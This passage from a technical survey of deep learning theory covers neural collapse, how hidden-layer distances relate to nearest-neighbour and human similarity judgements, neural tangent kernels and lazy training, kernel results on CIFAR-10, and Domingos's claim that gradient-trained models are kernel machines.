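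A network that did collapse new inputs would be a poor measure of similarity. Hui and colleagues give the example of ten classes of image, five of animals and five of objects. If a network trained to separate animals from objects maps every image to one of two points, no classifier using its features can score above 20 per cent on the ten classes. They tested a similar case by training networks on two broad groups and then fine-tuning them on the classes within each group. Networks that had collapsed more before fine-tuning did worse afterwards.

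Papyan and colleagues reported that test accuracy improves during the collapse. It rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of about a third of a percentage point. On ImageNet, however, it fell for two of the three architectures.

The training algorithm also affects whether neural collapse emerges. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared six algorithms in about 3,900 training runs. The decisive factor was weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The popular optimiser Adam adds this pull to the gradient before rescaling it, while its successor AdamW applies the pull separately. Even in AdamW's best run, the mismatch between class vectors and class means was 0.49, compared with 0.17 for Adam and 0.13 for plain stochastic gradient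 descent. This is partly because NC3 requires the class vectors to add up to zero, as the centred class means do. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of AdamW, with more than two classes, the sum of the class vectors settles at a nonzero value.

The mismatch shrank steadily as the mixture of the two optimisers approached Adam, while validation accuracy hardly changed. NC4 held in every run with training accuracy near 100 per cent, regardless of the other three measures. A network can therefore make the same decisions as a nearest-mean rule without having the geometry that would make it a nearest-mean rule.

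Theorists first explained collapse with the unconstrained features model, in which the optimiser can set each training example's hidden vector freely. Collapse is the best solution in this model under the usual losses. The proof does not use the images, so the model predicts the same end state for correct labels and random ones.

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof of NC1 for a deep network trained as a whole by gradient descent. The proof covers networks trained on squared loss with weight decay, with a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples and at least two linear layers at the end. If the outputs match the labels, examples of one class can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores. Weight decay balances the last two layers against each other,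 which removes almost all variation in those directions. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the best solutions for both architectures are approximately collapsed, and more tightly in deeper networks, though training may not reach those solutions.

### Do nearest neighbours make the same decisions?

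A nearest-neighbour rule on hidden vectors keeps all the training examples, so it could pick up structure within classes that a class mean averages away. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then classified each test image by a vote among its 30 nearest training images in the last hidden layer. For the deepest network, the vote matched the network's prediction almost every time. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels are right only about a third of the time on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the improvement comes from looking for neighbours in the learned space.

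High agreement partly follows from high accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 95 per cent of images must agree on at least 90 per cent. CIFAR-100 is a better test because networks of this type typically get about a fifth of its test images wrong. Near-total agreement there means that the nearest-neighbour classifier makes most of the same mistakes as the network.

But Cohen and colleagues found that two linear classifiers fitted to the same hidden vectors also matched the network very closely. When the classes form well-separated clusters, almost any sensible rule gives the same answers, so agreement with a nearest-neighbour vote does not show that the network works by consulting neighbours. The agreement also depends on the network generalising. With random labels, or with too little data and no weight decay, the vote and the network's output probabilities drew closer on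 training images but moved apart on test images. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reports that networks trained separately on the same data memorise it in different ways. A nearest-neighbour classifier would not vary like this, because its training examples and a few settings fully determine it.

Self-supervised models provide stronger evidence that learned distances can be meaningful. They train without class labels, so collapse onto labels cannot explain their accuracy. A typical method teaches a network to give similar vectors to different crops of one photograph. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, reached 83.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes with nearest neighbours and 86.5 per cent with a linear classifier trained on the same features. Labelled datasets did influence its training indirectly, because Meta's team chose many of the training images for their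 resemblance to images in ImageNet and similar datasets.

### Human judgements and adversarial examples

People's judgements of similarity offer a check that does not depend on class labels. Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted versions of it in 2018, and asked which version was closer to the original. Their measure, LPIPS, compares two images by their activations at several layers of a network:

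d(x, x') = Σ_l avg over positions of ‖v_l ⊙ (a_l(x) − a_l(x'))‖²,

where a_l holds the activations at one position of layer l, scaled to unit length, and the weights v_l multiply each channel. At each layer this is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal matrix, computed on activations in place of pixels. LPIPS agreed with people more often than pixel distance did. So did the activations without any fitted weights, and this held for networks trained on very different tasks, including some without labels.

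DreamSim, a successor from 2023, extends the comparison from distortions to whole scenes that differ in layout, pose or content. It combines existing networks, fine-tuned on about 20,000 sets of three images on which people agreed. On held-out examples, it picks the same image as people do about 96 per cent of the time. Because it was trained on human judgements, it is weaker evidence of what networks learn without them.

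Manoj Kumar and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched human judgments of image similarity more closely, but only up to a point. The most accurate networks did worse than moderately accurate ones. This makes sense if a classifier gains accuracy partly by discarding differences that people see but that don't affect the label.

Adversarial examples are a more serious mismatch. These are images with a small, deliberate change that people barely notice but that makes a network predict another class. For a small change δ, the squared distance between hidden vectors is approximately

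‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² ≈ δᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) δ,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. Around each input the network therefore has its own Mahalanobis metric, with M = J(x)ᵀJ(x). The average gradient outer product, the subject of a later section, averages matrices of a similar kind over the data.

Such a metric can stretch a few directions far more than others. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size, random signs and total squared length 1. Changing every pixel by ε, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about ε. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by √3072 · ε, about 55 times as much, even though both altered images are the same pixel distance from the original.

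Collapse makes predictions only slightly harder to flip. Papyan and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip the network's prediction, and measured it as a fraction of the image's norm. The median increase in this fraction was 0.025 from the first epoch without training errors to the last epoch of training.

Images that look nothing alike to a person can also be close neighbours for the network. Sara Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that one can alter a photograph almost invisibly so that its hidden vector nearly matches that of an unrelated image.

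Earlier layers can reveal some adversarial manipulations. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who looked up each test image's nearest training examples at every hidden layer. Most of the neighbours' labels matched the network's prediction for ordinary images, but not for adversarial ones. Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner later constructed adversarial images that evade this check as well.

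## When is training the same as regression with a fixed kernel, and how good are such kernels?

The tangent kernel is derived from the training rule, unlike the hidden-layer distances in the previous section, which describe a network after training. Under some conditions this kernel stays almost constant throughout training, and one can then calculate the trained network's predictions without training the network.

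### From gradient descent to a kernel

As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, in which the weights follow a smooth path with velocity dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Take the squared loss L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not x is a training example, then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

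Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and K_t(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x') is the tangent kernel at time t. Each training example changes f(x) in proportion to its current error multiplied by its similarity to x. If the output for one photograph of a dog is too low, correcting it also raises the output for every image that has a positive kernel value with that photograph.

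The equation holds for networks of any width. But its kernel depends on the gradients, which depend on the weights, so the kernel changes as the weights change. The equation alone therefore does not give the trained network's predictions.

### If the kernel stays fixed

Suppose that K_t keeps its initial value K throughout. Write u for the list of outputs on the training examples. As Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, point out, training then follows the same equation as kernel regression,

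du/dt = −K(u − y),

where K is now the Gram matrix. Along each eigenvector of K the error shrinks by a factor e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue, and what happens along one eigenvector has no effect on the others. In the two-point example from the first section, one unit of training time removes 75 per cent of any error in the equal-label pattern (eigenvalue 1.37) and 47 per cent in the opposite-label pattern (0.63).

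Integrating the equation for a new input x gives the prediction at the end of training:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − u₀),

where f₀ is the function that the network computes before training and u₀ lists its values on the training examples. If f₀ is zero everywhere, this is exactly kernel ridge regression without a penalty.

Stopping training early has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty. After time t, training has recovered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, while ridge regression with penalty δ recovers λ/(λ + δ). With δ = 1/t, both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) reports this similarity in experiments.

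A network with random weights computes a nonzero function f₀ before training, and part of f₀ remains after training as noise in the predictions away from the training examples. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes most of this noise. Arora and colleagues instead multiply the network's output by a small constant, which makes f₀ small.

### Why great width keeps the kernel fixed

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units,

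f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The function σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Taking the gradients with respect to vⱼ and wⱼ gives the tangent kernel

K(x, x') = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x') + vⱼ² σ'(wⱼ·x) σ'(wⱼ·x') x·x'].

At the start of training, the kernel is an average over m independent random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a definite value as m grows. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore start with almost the same kernel.

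The kernel also barely changes during training. The gradient for each weight is of order 1/√m, so each weight moves by about 1/√m, which changes the output by about 1/√m · 1/√m = 1/m. Over m units these changes add up to order 1, enough to fit the labels. But each unit has hardly moved, so each term in the average, and therefore the kernel, changes by only about 1/√m. In the limit, the network can fit any labels that the kernel can while its kernel stays fixed.

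Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved a result of this kind for fully connected networks of any depth in 2018 and named the neural tangent kernel. Their proof takes the layers to infinite width one at a time and covers only a finite training time. Arora and colleagues removed both restrictions. They showed that, with high probability, a sufficiently wide ReLU network trained to the end makes a prediction within ε of kernel regression at a given test input. The required width is polynomial in the number of training examples, among other quantities, and may be very large. Even for the initial kernel alone, the width they prove sufficient grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16.

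Trained networks can closely match the infinite-width solution at widths well below those such bounds require. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced a software library for infinite-width kernels, compared the exact infinite-width solution with an ensemble of 100 trained networks with 2,048 units per hidden layer. The training curves and predictions agreed closely.

The factor 1/√m matters as much as the width for keeping the kernel fixed. If we divide by m instead, which theorists call the mean-field scaling, each unit has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by an amount of order 1. The kernel then changes during training, even in an infinitely wide network.

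### What the limiting kernel compares

For the one-hidden-layer network the limit has a closed form, which Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write with an extra factor of 2. If θ is the angle between x and x',

K(x, x') = ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ [cos θ (1 − θ/π) + ((π − θ) cos θ + sin θ)/π].

For two inputs of length 1, the kernel is 2 when the inputs are identical and 0.32 when they are perpendicular. The formula for fully connected networks with more layers is more complicated, but it too depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them.

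For images scaled to equal length, the kernel is a function of pixel distance. Brightness values are never negative, so the angle between two images is at most 90 degrees, and in that range the one-hidden-layer kernel falls steadily as the distance grows. An image's nearest neighbours under this kernel are therefore the same as under raw pixel distance, as with the Gaussian kernel. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would make the images unrecognisable but leave the kernel unchanged.

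A tangent kernel without convolutions should therefore perform about as well as a Gaussian kernel, and it does. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracies on MNIST of 98.6 per cent for the tangent kernel and 98.8 per cent for the Gaussian kernel. On 90 small tabular datasets, the tangent kernel averaged 83.2 per cent and the Gaussian kernel 83.4 per cent. An earlier comparison had found the tangent kernel more accurate on these datasets, but its lead disappeared when Shankar and colleagues tuned both kernels on four splits of each dataset instead of one.

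### Lazy training without great width

The smallest example of a changing tangent kernel is the model f(x) = a·w·x, with one input and two weights. Its gradients are wx with respect to a and ax with respect to w, so

K(x, x') = (a² + w²) x x'.

Train it on a single example, f(1) = 1, which requires aw = 1. Under gradient flow a² and w² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant, and the final value of the factor a² + w² follows from

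(a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w².

If training starts from a = 10 and w = 0, the factor goes from 100 to √(100² + 4), about 100.02, so the kernel barely changes. If it starts from a = w = 0.1, the difference is zero, both weights end at 1, and the factor goes from 0.02 to 2. The same model trained on the same example can therefore have a nearly fixed kernel or one that grows a hundredfold, depending on its initial weights.

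Researchers call the first case lazy training, or the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, hidden activations and the tangent kernel change substantially. In the lazy case here, w moves from 0 to only about 0.1, and the large value of a scales the hidden activation wx up to x. Both runs end with f(x) = x, so one cannot always tell the regimes apart from the trained function.

The path to that function does differ. With the kernel frozen at its initial factor of 0.02, the second model would take 34 units of time to bring the output from 0.01 to 0.5. It takes only 2.3 because the growing kernel speeds up learning.

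With several inputs, the kernel can change shape as well as size. If x and w are vectors and f(x) = a(w·x), the tangent kernel is xᵀ(a²I + wwᵀ)x', which is the inner product of a Mahalanobis metric. After training from small weights of equal size, the squared length of w equals a², so squared distances along w count twice as much as those perpendicular to it. After training from a = 10 and w = 0, wwᵀ is negligible, so all directions still count almost equally.

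Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that the lazy regime has more to do with scale than with neural networks or width. Multiply a model's output by a constant α. To change the output by 1, the unscaled model now has to change by only 1/α, so for large α the weights move very little and the model stays close to its linear approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀),

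whose gradients, and therefore whose kernel, are constant. In the toy model with output α·a·w·x, starting from a = 1 and w = 0, the kernel grows by 124 per cent during training for α = 1, by 2 per cent for α = 10 and by 0.02 per cent for α = 100.

The initial output has to be close to zero, because α multiplies it too. From a = w = 1 with α = 10, the model starts with an output of 10, and training must shrink the weights to correct it, which reduces the kernel to a tenth of its initial size. Subtracting the initial output from the model avoids this. Essentially any model with adjustable parameters then becomes lazy for large enough α. Examples include wide networks with the 1/√m factor and small ReLU networks that start with large random weights, since doubling the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four.

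Lazy training makes a network easier to analyse but not necessarily better. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks classified images less accurately when a large α made their training lazy. The comparison is clean because the architecture and data were the same in both regimes.

*Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example from a different task, in which a network learns a single image as a function from pixel positions to colours. After 1,000 training steps, the network's reconstruction of a photograph of a flower reached 32.1 decibels, a logarithmic measure of accuracy, while the tangent-kernel approximation of the same training reached 18.9. The network's squared error was therefore about 21 times lower. With unlimited training time the kernel reached 101.8 decibels, but this is a weak achievement, because kernel regression without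 a penalty reproduces any training labels.

Cutting a hole in the photograph gives a real test because it removes those pixels from the training data. Inside the hole, the kernel scored higher, at 12.1 decibels to the network's 9.0. But Mallak and colleagues found the network's picture better to look at, because it filled the hole with something like flowers while the kernel filled it with a blur. A blur is a safe guess under squared error, so the score alone is misleading here.

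### Learning curves and the preference for simple functions

Simon and colleagues list kernel regression among the solvable settings of deep learning theory, and compare such settings to the harmonic oscillator in physics. For a fixed kernel one can predict the test error at each size of training set. The eigenlearning paper from the first section does this with the eigenvalues λᵢ of the kernel's eigenfunctions and the coefficients vᵢ of the target function along them. After n examples the learnability of eigenfunction i is

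ℓᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + c), where the threshold c solves Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) + δ/c = n.

Without noise in the labels, the predicted squared error on new inputs is

E(n) = n/(n − Σᵢ ℓᵢ²) · Σᵢ (1 − ℓᵢ)² vᵢ².

Regression learns the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are well above c and misses those whose eigenvalues are well below it. More examples lower c, so regression learns more eigenfunctions. If the eigenvalues fall off as a power of their rank, n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n eigenfunctions, and the error comes mainly from the part of the target in the remaining ones. If vᵢ² falls off as i^(−1−b), with b not too large, this part shrinks as n^(−b). With b = 0.5, four times as many examples halve the error.

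The eigenvalues also produce the preference for simple functions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the largest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel belong to functions that vary slowly, so training fits the slow variations in the labels first and the fast ones much later. On photographs, the largest eigenvalues belong to the low-degree polynomials from the first section, so training fits those first.

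The strength of the preference depends on which layers one trains. If only the last layer of the one-hidden-layer network learns, the second term in the sum over units drops out, leaving the representation kernel of the random hidden layer. Under this last-layer kernel, the distance between the feature vectors of two unit-length inputs at a small angle θ is about θ. Under the full tangent kernel, it is about √(2θ/π), so making the angle 100 times smaller makes the distance only 10 times smaller. The full kernel's features therefore respond more sharply to small changes of the input. Bietti and Mairal prove a general version of this result. They also show that the full kernel, though less stable in this sense, can approximate a wider range of functions than the last-layer kernel can.

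### Convolutional kernels

A kernel that depends only on lengths and angles in pixel space cannot classify photographs very well. The Gaussian kernel in the comparison by Shankar and colleagues reached 57.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above nearest neighbours on raw pixels but far below any good network. In the limit of infinitely many filters per layer, convolutional networks have tangent kernels that also depend on how the pixels are arranged.

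Such a kernel computes the similarity between small patches of the two images and combines the results layer by layer. Without pooling, the last step adds up the similarities between patches at the same position in both images, so an image with a dog on the left and one with a dog on the right get a low similarity. With global average pooling, where the network averages its last activations over all positions, the kernel averages the similarities over all pairs of positions.

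Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* that, if shifted images wrap around at the edges, regression with the pooled kernel on the original training set makes the same predictions as regression with the unpooled kernel on a training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. With the pooled kernel, one training example of the thin vertical line in the 8 × 8 image would therefore cover all eight positions. This invariance comes from the design of the architecture, not from training.

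Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute these kernels exactly and ran the first full test on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training images without augmenting them with altered copies. For a fair comparison, they trained the finite networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. With 11 layers and pooling, the kernel reached 77.4 per cent accuracy and the network 82.9 per cent.

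In their experiments without pooling, the kernel beat the network at 3, 4 and 6 layers. But the network's accuracy kept improving with depth, from 60.0 per cent at 3 layers to 75.6 at 21, while the kernel's stayed between 64 and 66. Lee and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that using the same filters at every position helps only in narrow networks, far from the kernel limit.

### The contest on CIFAR-10

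Li and colleagues noticed that shifting an image so that it wraps around produces unrealistic pictures, such as a dog with its head at the right edge and its body at the left. They limited how many pixels an image could shift and added mirror images of the training photographs. The tangent kernel then reached 81.4 per cent. The best limit was 12 or 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 but only 4 on Fashion-MNIST, where the products are already centred. The tangent kernel reached 94.1 per cent there, compared with 89.7 for the Gaussian kernel machine in the second section and 96.9 for the best network.

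They gained more by cutting 2,048 random patches out of the training images, using them as the filters of a first layer, and computing the kernel on that layer's output. This raised the tangent kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.4 per cent and that of the corresponding last-layer kernel to 88.9 per cent, about the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Because the patches come from the data, these kernels adapt to the images to some extent, although not to their labels.

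Shankar and colleagues used last-layer kernels throughout and dropped the patches. They derived the kernel of a simple ten-layer convolutional network. Without augmentation, the kernel was 87.5 per cent accurate and the network 91.2 per cent. A variant of the kernel with a Gaussian function in place of the ReLU reached 89.8 per cent once they added mirror images. The network reached 93.4 per cent with mirror images, and 96.0 per cent with random crops and blanked-out squares as well.

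They could not use the extra augmentation with the kernel because it required too much computation. Training a network on altered images adds almost no computation, but a kernel method has to compare every altered image with every other. They estimated that 100 altered copies of each image would make the Gram matrix 10,000 times larger and might make solving the equations a million times slower.

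Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, handled the heavy computation by spreading it over many machines. They expanded CIFAR-10 twentyfold, to a million images, by mirroring and slightly shifting the images and changing their colour and contrast. Their kernel, from a tuned version of the ten-layer network, reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, which still appears to be the best published score for a fixed kernel. Its error of 8.8 per cent is more than twice that of the best ten-layer network, 4.0 per cent.

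| Kernel | Training images | Kernel accuracy | Matching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, tangent | 50,000 | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Li and colleagues, tangent, limited shifts | 50,000 plus mirror images | 81.4% | not given |
| Li and colleagues, tangent, with patches | 50,000 plus mirror images | 88.4% | not given |
| Shankar and colleagues, last-layer | 50,000 plus mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
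| Adlam and colleagues, tuned network | 1,000,000 after augmentation | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The last row is not a strict match, since the network and the kernel differ in some details of architecture and augmentation. The table also includes both tangent kernels, which correspond to training every layer, and last-layer kernels, which correspond to training only the last layer. The tangent kernels have no clear advantage, and Lee and colleagues found that last-layer kernels often do better. So the infinite-width limit leaves out most of what real networks gain from training their hidden layers.

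Shankar and colleagues preprocessed their images by whitening, a linear map that gives all principal directions of the pixel data more nearly equal variance. Euclidean distance after full whitening is Mahalanobis distance. Without whitening, the accuracy of a five-layer kernel fell from 85.8 to 77.7 per cent, while that of the matching network fell only from 89.8 to 87.8. Plausibly, the network can largely correct a poor input metric during training, whereas a fixed kernel cannot.

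Training settings also affect how networks compare with kernels. In figures that Adlam and colleagues cite from Lee and colleagues, a kernel for a pooled convolutional network had an accuracy of 84.8 per cent with augmented data. The finite network had 84.4 per cent with a small learning rate and no weight decay, and 86.7 per cent with a large learning rate and weight decay. Lee and colleagues identified a large learning rate and weight decay as settings that break the correspondence between networks and kernels. But without pooling, the finite network was more than ten points ahead of the kernel even with the small learning rate, so these settings cannot fully explain the gap.

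Fixed kernels sometimes match or beat neural networks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, Adlam and colleagues scored 44.7 per cent without augmentation, between the published 43.1 and 45.4 per cent of two modern networks. In predicting how well altered virus proteins function, their kernels beat the best earlier results on three of six splits of the data and fell somewhat short on the other three. On a benchmark of small molecules, a kernel derived from a simple graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for comparable finite networks and 0.301 for the best specialised network.

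### How error falls with more data

Comparing kernels at a single training set size can miss a difference that grows with more data. Adlam and colleagues measured learning curves with up to five million examples from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. At that size, the kernel values alone take up about 100 terabytes. Past the first hundred or so examples, the squared error fell as n^(−b), where n is the number of examples, over four to five orders of magnitude in n. The exponent b was smallest for the fully connected kernel and largest for the convolutional kernel with pooling.

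This fits the formula for learning curves, in which the exponent depends on how the target spreads over the kernel's eigenfunctions. An architecture suited to images gives a kernel whose leading eigenfunctions capture more of the target.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran made the corresponding comparison with real networks in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). They found realistic settings in which a finite network's error falls with a clearly better exponent in the number of training examples, n, than the error of its tangent kernel. This was true of both the infinite-width kernel and the empirical kernel of the network before training. The network's relative advantage therefore grows with more data. For example, if a kernel's error fell as n^(−0.25) and a network's as n^(−0.5), 16 times as many examples would halve the kernel's error and quarter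 the network's.

They also trained the network on a constant number of examples before computing its tangent kernel. This improved the kernel, but its error still fell more slowly than the network's. This suggests that the network keeps adapting its similarity function as it trains on more examples, and that no kernel fixed in advance can improve as quickly. The section after next covers direct measurements of how the kernel changes.

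In one experiment by Adlam and colleagues, however, a pooled kernel practically matched a standard convolutional network. Trained on 1.6 million synthetic images, the kernel scored 89.1 per cent on the real CIFAR-10 test set and the network, a ResNet-18, scored 89.0 per cent. Such a network usually scores around 95 per cent when trained on the real images, so the synthetic images may have lowered its accuracy. If they did, the tie is weak evidence that the kernel was as good as the network.

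### Nearly fixed kernels in fine-tuning

Lazy training is more likely when a large language model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a specific task, than during pretraining, which changes the model's features enormously. The pretrained weights already serve the task fairly well, there may be only a few dozen new examples, and a small change to the weights can be enough.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. They computed the empirical tangent kernel of a pretrained model and compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression, provided that a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for instance, the model would complete "It was ___" with "great"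 or "terrible". They also extended the theory to Adam, which rescales the gradients and so does not follow the simple equation for gradient flow.

The prompt probably matters for the same reason that the initial output matters in the toy model. A model that has learned to fill in missing words gives sensible outputs for the prompt before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has to change little. A newly added output layer with random weights lacks this advantage.

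A fixed kernel in fine-tuning also differs greatly from the kernel of a random network, because it is computed from gradients at the pretrained weights and so includes the features that pretraining produced. Its success shows that fine-tuning on these tasks needs few new features, but does not explain how pretraining produced the existing ones.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland applied the same equation to single training steps in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They split the effect of one step on the probability of another answer into three factors: the model's current probabilities, the empirical tangent kernel between the two examples, and the error on the training example. The kernel can change, as long as the relative sizes of its values, which determine which examples influence each other most, stay fairly stable.

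They used this decomposition to explain why long preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, can make even the preferred answer less likely. Pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely removes almost no probability from it. Because all probabilities must add up to 1, the update also lowers most other answers and moves their probability to whichever answer was already most likely. The kernel determines how far this spreads to other prompts, but the effect itself comes from how the model turns scores into probabilities.

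## Is every network trained by gradient descent a kernel machine?

With a fixed tangent kernel, training a network amounts to kernel regression. Domingos extended the claim to kernels that change during training, arguing that every differentiable model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, whatever its architecture. His theorem is correct, and the proof takes only a few lines. The dispute is about whether the resulting formula should be called a kernel machine and what it implies about representation learning.

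### The theorem and its proof

The proof starts from the gradient-flow equation of the previous section, here for any differentiable loss:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t),

where K_t is again the tangent kernel and eᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on training example i (for the squared loss, the current error). Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

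f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt.

The prediction is now the initial output plus one contribution from each training example. Domingos then multiplies and divides each contribution by the path kernel, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt / P(x, xᵢ).

A sum of kernels is a kernel, so P is one too. The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the negative of a weighted average of the example's loss derivative over training, with the most weight on the moments when the example was most similar to the query. Because the tangent kernel can be negative, this is not always an ordinary average, and dividing by P(x, xᵢ) fails if it is zero.

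If the tangent kernel is constant, it cancels out of the fraction and aᵢ is the same for every query, so lazy training gives an ordinary kernel machine. aᵢ is also the same for every query if the kernel changes only in overall size, as in the one-input model a·w·x from the previous section. If the kernel changes shape, aᵢ generally depends on the query.

### Superposition and representation learning

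The weights have a similar formula. Gradient flow moves them at the rate −Σᵢ eᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θ_t), so at the end of training

θ_T = θ₀ − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θ_t) dt.

Domingos therefore calls the weights a superposition of the training examples, each represented by its gradients. On this view, a network compares a query with all its training examples at once, without storing them separately or computing a Gram matrix. He also thought this made networks easier to interpret, because the path kernel defines the space in which to look for the training examples closest to a query. Inputs that are far apart can be close in that space, such as those at different peaks of a sine wave.

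This view is also why he doubted that deep learning discovers new representations. He argued that deep learning, like other kernel methods, relies on predefined features, here the gradients of a predefined function, and that gradient descent only selects among them.

But only the architecture is predefined. The gradients also depend on the weights, which training determines. In the previous section's model a(w·x), for instance, training from small weights turns w towards a direction that predicts the labels. The tangent kernel then stretches distances along that direction, so nobody could have written down this kernel before training.

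Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that if the last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to its weights is the vector of last-hidden-layer activations. The tangent kernel therefore includes that layer's representation kernel as a term, and the path kernel adds up this term over training. Any features the last hidden layer learned are already in the kernel, so their emergence is still feature learning, even if one calls it "selection".

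### Why query-dependent coefficients matter

In a remark after the proof, Domingos concedes that aᵢ and f₀ depend on x, but says that the aᵢ play a role similar to the weights in an ordinary kernel machine. A simple case shows how they differ from ordinary weights. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and one training example has a loss derivative of −1 in the first unit and −0.2 in the second. Query A has a tangent-kernel similarity to the example of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, while query B has a similarity of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The path kernel between the example and either query is 1, but the example raises the output by 1 for A and by only 0.2 for B, so no single weight for the example is right for both.

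If the coefficients may depend on the query x, almost any function can be written in this form. For any function f and any kernel that is always positive, such as the Gaussian, setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and all other coefficients to zero makes the sum equal f(x) for every x. This works even for a lookup table or a network whose weights someone chose by hand. The theorem's content is therefore its specific formula for the coefficients, which only restates the integral from the previous step.

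Courtois and colleagues also find the dependence on x hard to interpret and prefer to leave the result as an integral. They point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at every moment, with coefficients −eᵢ(t) that do not depend on the query. Training adds up many kernel machines with different kernels, and the sum need not be a kernel machine.

In another remark, Domingos removes the query from the coefficients by moving the loss derivative into the kernel:

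Q(x, xᵢ) = ∫ eᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt,

with every coefficient equal to −1. But Q uses the error of its second argument only, so it is generally not symmetric. Suppose that two training examples have a tangent-kernel similarity of 1 throughout the two units of time. Example 1 has loss derivatives of −1 and then −0.2, and example 2 has −1 throughout. Then Q(x₂, x₁) is −1.2 and Q(x₁, x₂) is −2. If x is a new image without a label, Q(xᵢ, x) is not even defined. Without symmetry, Q is not an inner product of feature vectors, and the theory of eigenfunctions and learning curves no longer applies.

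Gradient descent produces a proper kernel machine if the loss derivatives for all training examples are proportional to the same function of time, eᵢ(t) = cᵢ g(t), with g never negative. The kernel is then ∫ g(t) K_t(x, x') dt and the coefficients are −cᵢ. Ordinary training with squared loss is unlikely to meet this condition, because networks fit some examples much earlier than others.

Domingos notes that a penalty R(θ) on the weights adds −∫ ∇f(x)·∇R dt to the initial output f₀(x). With weight decay, R = (λ/2)‖θ‖², and for a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, ∇f(x)·θ equals D·f(x). The extra term is then −λD ∫ f_t(x) dt, so the part of the formula outside the kernel sum includes the network's output throughout training.

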